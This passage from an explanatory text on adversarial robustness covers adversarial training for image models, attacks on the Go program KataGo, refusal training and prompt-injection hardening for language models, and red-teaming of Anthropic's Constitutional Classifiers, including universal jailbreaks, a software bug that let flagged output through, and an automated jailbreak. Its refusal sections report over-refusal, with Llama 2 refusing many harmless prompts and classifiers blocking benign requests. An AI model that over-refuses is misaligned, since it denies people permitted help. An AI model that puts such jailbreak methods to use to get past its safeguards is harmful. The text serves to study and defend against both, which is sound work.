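Training on attacks prepared in advance fails for a related reason. In the earlier example of a linear model with 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, an attacker could move the score by 1.0 by matching the sign of every weight. If training on a stored set of altered inputs flips half of those signs, the stored alterations push the score up about as often as down, and mostly cancel. The model seems immune, but an attacker who reads the new signs can again move the score by 1.0. Training therefore has to include a new search for attacks each time the weights change, or the model will learn to resist attacks designed for its earlier weights.

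Many other defences failed when someone tested them again. In *Deep Learning*, a 2021 talk, Carlini reported that he and his colleagues had broken all 13 defences they tested from three leading conferences, reducing accuracy under attack to roughly 0%. They mostly adapted known attack techniques to each defence. Adversarial training has lasted much better. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, the entry for the 2017 method still classifies 44.04% of attacked images correctly, less than two percentage points below the accuracy originally reported against a 20-step attack.

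However, later work found that PGD training mainly protects against the types of attack used in training, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

### The best scores on RobustBench

The leaderboard lists each model's standard accuracy and its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. The table shows the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 entries from selected years, as of April 2026, for attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

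| Entry | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, RobustBench's leading model scores 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack.

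Most of these figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, so that designers don't build defences that withstand only AutoAttack. MeanSparse, a modified version of the 2024 model, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack adapted to the modification reduces that to 73.10%, below the score of the original model. Another entry falls from 18.50% to 7.40%.

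In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report a score of 74.97%, higher than any in the table, with 95.76% standard accuracy. They ran the AutoAttack test themselves, and the leaderboard doesn't list the result. Given what happened with MeanSparse, a lead of about one point should be tested with an adaptive attack before it is accepted.

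### The price in accuracy, data and computing

Papers on robust models usually report standard accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The last two columns show their average loss of standard accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a similar ordinarily trained network and with the best ordinarily trained model of any kind.

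| Test and permitted change | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against similar network | Loss against best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

About half of the "similar" networks are approximate matches, because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points. These averages include entries going back to 2018, and the best recent models lose less.

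Training a model against an attacker should reduce its accuracy somewhat if Ilyas and colleagues were right that ordinary models use faint patterns that predict the answer but are easy to reverse. The model has to stop using those patterns, and it also needs a more complicated boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could classify accurately with ordinary training.

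Whether training a model to resist attacks is worth the extra errors on unaltered images depends on how often an attacker is present and which ordinary model would be used instead. The ordinary model on RobustBench errs on 5.22% of unaltered images and all attacked ones. Bartoldson and colleagues' model errs on 6.32% of unaltered images and 26.29% of attacked ones. By the formula from the first section, their model makes fewer errors overall if an attacker is present at least 1.5% of the time. But the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model errs on only 0.5% of unaltered images. If it also errs on every attacked image, the break-even point rises to 7.3%.

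In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and concluded that a model needs more training examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. With too few examples, the model can overfit to the attacks on its training images. Robey describes this problem, called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines as adversarial training continues.

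Image generators have eased this shortage. Wu and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10's own images and another on a mixture that was nine-tenths generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million. The mixture raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 56.9% to 73.8%, and standard accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. Generated images alone did almost as well. The improvement needed no new photographs of the ten classes, but it makes comparisons of accuracy harder. A robust model trained on millions of extra images may match an ordinary model trained without them, which would make the standard accuracy lost through robust training look smaller than it is.

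The search also adds computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. They trained their best model to recognise ten kinds of object in tiny pictures, using 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

They also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the size of the model and the amount and quality of the data. The laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computing power a developer uses. Reaching that level by their method would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. This estimate extrapolates over nearly nine powers of ten, so the exact number is unreliable, but it is still good evidence that developers need better methods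 and not just more computing power.

The ceiling on accuracy may come partly from the test images. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong, and they misclassified many of them too. Assuming that people would get every other image right, they estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked set at 90.5%. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Removing those raises the model's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid images explain why nobody can reach 100% but don't account for the model doing worse than people.

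### A guarantee from random noise

Certified robustness replaces testing against attacks with a proof that no change to an input within a given distance can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, a widely studied method, works with almost any classifier. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the guarantee that most later work on the method uses.

The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The top answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

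$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The distance is Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies moves with the input, and the old and new clouds overlap. A short move can therefore change only a limited share of the votes. In this example, an attacker who changes the input by 0.3 could reduce the top answer's share from 90% to about 75% at worst. The guarantee ends at 0.64, where that share could fall to 50%.

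More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy images. If $\sigma$ rises to 1 and the top answer's share falls to 60%, with 40% for the runner-up, the radius shrinks to 0.25. The system must also estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is about 87%, which cuts the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. The developer has to run the classifier 1,000 times to get this result for one picture.

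The certificate doesn't show that the answer is right, so a model can be provably stable while labelling a dog as a cat. It also doesn't cover a rotated picture, a sticker or any other change that exceeds the radius. Even the usual benchmark attack exceeds the radius of 0.64 in the example above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of just under 3/255 to every value, or less than half of 1/255 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

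Other methods directly prove how robust a model is to limited changes to each pixel, but the resulting models are much less accurate on ordinary images. One RobustBench entry classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Such a narrow range is rare in this field.

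### Three attempts to repair a Go program

KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that beat it in more than 97% of games when it ran at superhuman settings. They succeeded even though Go should be an easier case for adversarial training than photographs, because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a program can play as many practice games as its owner can pay for.

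The researchers trained these attackers by having them play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers didn't learn to play Go well. An early one got KataGo to pass too soon and lose on a strict reading of the scoring rules. A more serious one, the cyclic attack, lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to prevent the capture.

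The attack could beat KataGo even when the program searched for longer, examining up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without computer help.

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests this defence and two others. By December 2023, the training had made KataGo resistant to the original attack. The researchers then trained new attackers against this version. One won 91% of its games by inducing KataGo to give stones away for nothing. Another used a new form of the cyclic attack and won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

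In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attackers to the training data. The researchers trained an old attacker further against the May 2024 version of KataGo, and it won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The new ring was larger and more oblong. The researchers note that such differences hardly affect correct play and that a person can handle all of these shapes easily.

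For another defence, the researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo against it, then trained a new attacker against the updated KataGo, and repeated this over several rounds. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but a newly trained attacker still beat it reliably.

The researchers also suspected the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore fail to track a large ring of stones. They trained another Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation.

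The repairs made KataGo harder to attack. New attackers had to be trained, and they won less often against the hardened program than the original attacker had won against the undefended one, though the win rates aren't directly comparable because KataGo's thinking time varied. But even after training on thousands of dangerous rings, KataGo did not learn the general rule that a surrounded ring is in danger. It learned only about the rings it had seen, which left it vulnerable to others.

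### Teaching a language model to refuse

Developers of language models usually begin with refusal training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they collect harmful requests with suitable refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then train the model to make those replies more likely. Later they train the model to favour the better of two replies to the same request, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Neither stage includes attacks unless the developer adds them to the requests.

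Further training can also undo part of the effect. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing power an attacker needs to break a model at successive stages of training. One attack that needs little computing power became more successful with each stage. After a stage that followed DPO, it broke the model on 90% of requests, far more than after DPO or supervised fine-tuning, and it needed less computing power. A stage that rewards something other than safety may unintentionally weaken refusals.

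The same paper compares three sizes of one model family, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest model was much more resistant to an attack that requires a long automated search, but nearly as vulnerable as the others to the attack that needs little computation. A developer who tested only the long-search attack would conclude that increasing model size had largely solved the problem.

Refusal training depends on recognising a request, which an attacker can disguise. Zou and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 to train on what happens inside the model when it begins to produce harmful text. Their method, called circuit breakers, compares the model's internal activations before training, $h(x)$, with those after, $h'(x)$. It minimises

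$$\max\big(0,\cos(h'(x),h(x))\big)\ \text{ on harmful text},\qquad \lVert h'(x)-h(x)\rVert^2\ \text{ on harmless text}$$

The first term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, so the model can no longer continue coherently. The second keeps everything else as it was. In principle, the form of the request shouldn't matter, because any successful jailbreak must lead to harmful text. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks still broke this defence on every target they tried. The training evidently hadn't covered every internal state from which a model can write harmful text.

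### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Adversarial training is harder for text than for images because automated search over words takes a lot of computation. Some researchers instead alter the model's internal activations during training, because these are continuous values that they can adjust using gradients. The model then learns to resist changes that may not correspond to any actual text, and some real attacks may fall outside the range of changes that training covered.

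*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses text attacks on a simpler task, classifying messages as spam or not. The classifiers were built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. A search program attacked each classifier over 5 to 60 rounds, depending on the model's size, and the classifier trained on the results. The search became stronger during training, increasing from 8 to 64 steps. The goal was for fewer than 10% of attacks to succeed in a final test with a 128-step search.

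The computing needed to reach this goal grew in proportion to the model's size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much computing for its defence. The computing needed for the original training grew faster, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. No model reached the goal when the researchers trained on a weaker attack that replaced words at random.

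These numbers are encouraging beside the $10^{30}$ operations for CIFAR-10, but the two goals are very different. A chatbot can fail in many more ways than a spam classifier, which has only two possible answers, and its attackers choose their own methods, whereas the classifier's trainers knew what kind of attack the final test would use. The Go experiments also suggest that success against a familiar opponent is limited evidence of robustness.

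AI companies now make agents more resistant to prompt injection by using attackers that learn. In 2025, Google DeepMind described a system that continually runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. The company trained Gemini on these attacks, teaching it to ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task.

OpenAI gave a similar account of its Atlas browser agent in December 2025. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, this model could simulate how the agent would respond. When it found a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trained the agent on it and released the hardened version. The company also said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

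A learning attacker that earns a reward for every success may find one trick and repeat it with small variations. The defence then improves against that trick, so the success rate in training falls even though other weaknesses remain. Developers can reward the attacker for novelty, but they need a separate attacker, trained from a different starting point, to check the result. An outside test of the finished product doesn't show how much the training contributed to its robustness, because the product usually also includes filters and limits on what the agent may do.

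### Harmless requests refused

Training a language model to resist attacks can make it refuse harmless requests, just as such training can lower other models' accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the training includes many disguised harmful requests, the easiest rule for the model to learn is to refuse anything that looks odd or touches on a dangerous subject. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, which had been heavily trained for safety, refused more than a third of them outright.

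Developers can reduce this by including harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, as the second term of the circuit-breaker method does in a general way. Ordinary use doesn't provide enough of these requests, because most everyday requests look nothing like an attack.

A small rise in the rate of false refusals can block many harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. New training raises the share of harmful requests it refuses from 90% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones from 0.5% to 1%. The service then refuses nine more harmful requests a day and about 5,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the nine concern biological weapons but not if they concern rude jokes, so a developer has reason to set a different level of caution for each subject. A nurse asking about lethal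 doses or a security engineer studying malware will also be refused much more often than someone planning a holiday.

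## One safeguard through successive rounds of testing and repair

A developer can also add a safeguard around a language model without changing the model's training. Anthropic has published tests of several versions of one such safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, so outsiders can follow how the results changed the design. The classifiers are language models fine-tuned to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. A jailbreak that works only once or twice would not give an untrained person the reliable answers needed at each of the many steps in making such a weapon.

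### Written rules and two classifiers

The 2025 design starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. The chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translate and reword these synthetic examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add attacks from automated red teaming, and a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers learn what not to block. If a new danger appears, the developers can write a rule and generate examples for it without waiting to collect real ones.

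The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier estimates, after every token of the model's reply, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. Users can therefore start reading before the whole reply has been checked.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from their red teaming to find out what each part of the safeguard contributed. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguard. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the replayed prompts.

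### Which system the 2025 figures describe

In the main test, Sharma and colleagues offered people up to $15,000 to break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. No strategy in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. One seemed to, but the researchers found that a bug in the software around the output classifier had let through up to 128 tokens of a reply after the classifier flagged it.

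The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and many more categories of permitted content. It raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In an automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

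People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, while the 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from the improved version, which faced only automated attacks and covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of rules, it refused about 1.74% of production traffic. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes it as not statistically significant.

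The same post reports a public test in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have neither advantage, but may have much longer than a week.

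### Judging the request and the reply together

Later testing found a weakness in using two separate classifiers. The input classifier scored only the request and the output classifier scored only the reply, so both could miss an exchange that was harmful as a whole when neither half looked harmful. Training each classifier on more examples could not fully solve this, because some of the information it needed was in the half it did not receive.

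Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then reads the reply alongside that request while the model is still writing. The change needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But that classifier is larger than the old output classifier, so running it over every reply increased the compute the safeguard used by half.

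During the same period, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released them, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

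Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on everything wastes most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the large one costs $c_2$, and the small one escalates a share $q$ of traffic, the average cost is

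$$c_1+q\,c_2$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade should then use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on all traffic. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient large classifier would have cut compute threefold without a cascade, so the cascade itself reduced compute by a factor of about 1.8.

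A cascade can also tolerate many false alarms in its first stage, because escalating a harmless request doesn't refuse it. If the small classifier escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and the large one blocks 1% of those, the cascade refuses only 0.1% of harmless exchanges. But an attack has to fool only one of the two classifiers. If the small classifier escalates 95% of attacks and the large one blocks 98% of those, the cascade stops 93.1% of attacks, which is lower than either rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from their earlier red teaming.

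### Probes on the model's activations

The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost. To replace it with something cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues used numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear model that takes these activations as its inputs and converts its score into a probability:

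$$z_t=w^{\top}\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the combined list of activations from all layers at token $t$, $w$ holds the weights, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

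A single odd token can produce a very high score, and one alarm is enough to cut off a reply. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

They found that an $M$ of about 16 worked best. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10. The +10 token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score of about −3.1 gives 4%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

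Training labels cause another difficulty. Each training exchange has one label for the whole of it, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent paragraph and only one of them goes on to something harmful. An ordinary loss would count that paragraph once as harmful and once as harmless, and would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for innocent text. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss $\ell_t$ at each token by how harmful the probe rates the text there:

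$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell_t,\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. For example, a harmful exchange might have just two positions, an innocent one that scores −4 and a harmful one that scores +4. The probe is right about both, but an unweighted average gives a loss of about 2.0, nearly all of it from the innocent position. The weights nearly eliminate that position's contribution, reducing the loss to about 0.02. If the whole exchange is harmless, the +4 is a false alarm, and the weights instead raise the loss from 2.0 to 4.0, so training puts more pressure on the probe to avoid confident mistakes.

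The probe did almost as well as the cascade's large classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. Leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting made it worse. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's. However, the attacks were stored ones that had not been adapted to the probe. The researchers also chose the best mixture for each pair using the test data itself, which inflates the combinations' results, though an equal mixture did nearly as well. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so its errors may affect chemists and biologists more. Like any classifier, it may also lose accuracy when its inputs change.

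In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

### Whether serious breaks became rarer

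Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The table shows computation relative to the separate classifiers, which are set at 100. The 95% intervals were calculated from the paper's counts, as the paper does not report them.

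| System | Serious breaks | Queries | Breaks per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Relative computation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
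| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The intervals assume that breaks occur independently and at a constant rate, in which case their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the chance of seeing exactly $k$ breaks is

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For the cascade with a probe, which had one break, the lower limit is 0.025, the $\lambda$ at which the chance of one or more breaks is 2.5%. The upper limit is 5.57, the $\lambda$ at which the chance of at most one break is 2.5%. Dividing both by 198 gives the range per thousand queries.

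All four intervals overlap, but two rates can still differ when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is fairer. The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier had 15 breaks between them, and the exchange classifier received about a quarter of their combined queries. If they were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 breaks about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the separate classifiers and the cascade with a probe gives 15%. Neither result is strong evidence of progress.

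The evidence is stronger when the three systems that read whole exchanges are pooled. Together they had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. If reading the whole exchange made no difference, the separate classifiers would have had at least 13 of the 21 breaks about 4.5% of the time, so the main repair probably helped. The paper also calls the cascade with a probe the most robust of the four systems, but the counts can't support that. If it were no harder to break than the other two exchange-reading systems, it would still have had at most one of the three systems' eight breaks about half the time. If it kept breaking once per 198,000 queries, testers would need about 1.6 million queries before the interval for its break rate lay entirely below the one for the separate classifiers.

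The real uncertainty is wider than these intervals. One skilled participant can find several related breaks, so the breaks aren't fully independent. The guarded model also changed between tests. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the two cascades, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The better guidance and larger rewards should have led to more breaks, which would mean the table understates the improvement. If the new questions were harder, they would have had the opposite effect.

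Universal jailbreaks, which had to get answers to all eight questions, show a similar pattern. Participants found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme turns up any therefore depends on who takes part as well as on the safeguard.

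The reduction in computation is much better established, because measuring it doesn't depend on counting rare events. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic describes compares the final system's 0.05% rate with the 0.38% from the original paper. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the final system refused more queries than either of the two systems before it.

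### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

An attack that gets past the classifiers can still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model got 74.2% right in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four options would get 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about 85%.

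Errors compound over a long procedure. An attacker who needs ten correct answers in a row would get all ten about 5% of the time with 74.2% accuracy on each answer, and less than 0.1% of the time with 49%. The lower accuracy would therefore hinder an attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong far more than the scores for single questions suggest.

This should only partly reassure defenders. An attacker who knows enough to check the answers, or to ask again when one looks doubtful, loses much less. The damage also depends on the method, as the 17-point gap between the two attacks shows, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. A more capable model could lose the same share of its ability and still give better answers than today's models.

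### Independent tests and a successor in 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak for the Constitutional Classifiers in about 660,000 queries. But the attack took months of research, and the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The attack targeted the version that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, four days before the background trial of the cascade with a probe began, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would have stopped the attack.

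The attack shows that a low break rate per query may offer little protection against automated attacks. It used nearly as many queries as all the participants together had sent to the separate classifiers, and UK AISI estimates that those queries cost about $330.

Anthropic has since used classifiers to guard against cyber attacks as well. Before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups helped to test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's search in July, described earlier, found none either.

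Researchers at Amazon reported a narrower failure, a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have stopped it from looking for. This led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June, three days after the release, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports the company's objection that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a commercial model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

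Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and all the dangerous ones score above 80. With a threshold of 80, an attack that lowers every score by 10 lets through dangerous requests that originally scored between 80 and 90. With a threshold of 60, the same attack lets through only requests that originally scored between 60 and 70, none of which are dangerous. The lower threshold creates a safety margin between 60 and 80, but the classifier also refuses every harmless request that scores in that range. Anthropic argues that the Amazon researchers only got requests within this kind of margin past the classifiers.

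The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover new kinds of attack. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both versions extremely strong.

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model was more capable at cyber attacks. But its classifiers block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, which suggests they have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. They still block more than the classifiers on Opus 5, a less tightly restricted model. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

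## Whether protection against one problem helps with the other

Anthropic's classifiers had to withstand deliberate attacks, but a safeguard must also handle ordinary changes in what people ask and how they ask it. If attacks and ordinary shifts exposed the same weakness, developers could fix it once and test for it with whichever method was easier. The evidence suggests that the two share a cause in some failures, mainly those involving noise and blur, but not in failures involving shortcuts.

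### One formula, two kinds of distance

Distributionally robust optimisation puts both problems into one formula. The developer chooses a way to measure the distance $D$ between two distributions and a limit $\rho$. Training then minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within that distance of $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

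Suppose $D$ is the furthest that any input has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$, with its correct answer unchanged. In the worst $Q$, every example has moved to the most damaging point within the allowed distance, and the formula becomes the one for adversarial training. If $D$ is the average movement instead, the adversary can change some images less and others more. Suppose half the images need a change of 0.2 before the model errs, and the rest need far more. A limit of 0.1 on each image prevents every new error, but an average limit of 0.1 allows errors on half of them, because the adversary can change those images by 0.2 and leave the rest alone.

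Now suppose $D$ measures how much more common cases become under $Q$, while the cases themselves stay the same. If no case can become more than five times as likely, a model that errs on 2% of cases under $P$ errs on at most 10% under $Q$. If $Q$ can freely change the proportions of known groups but nothing else, the worst $Q$ contains only the group on which the model does worst. Group DRO trains the model to minimise its loss on that group.

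Developers can make the worst-case loss manageable to compute by limiting either how far each input can move or how much the frequency of examples can change. The first limit lets them search around one example at a time. The second requires no search over inputs, because the worst weights depend only on the losses. But the two limits allow largely different changes. Reweighting a clinic's old photographs cannot produce one from a new camera, and the share of patients with pneumonia will not rise from 10% to 50% because of small changes to the pixels.

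A set of distributions wide enough to include both kinds of change can be useless for training. Suppose the set contains every distribution $Q$ made by replacing any 5% of the original probability. The worst $Q$ moves that 5% from inputs the model gets right to an input it gets wrong, so a 2% error rate rises to 7% and a 1% error rate rises to 6%. Every imperfect model's error rate rises by the same five percentage points, so minimising the worst case is the same as ordinary training. The shared formula therefore doesn't show that training for one problem protects against the other.

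### Errors in noise and errors nearby

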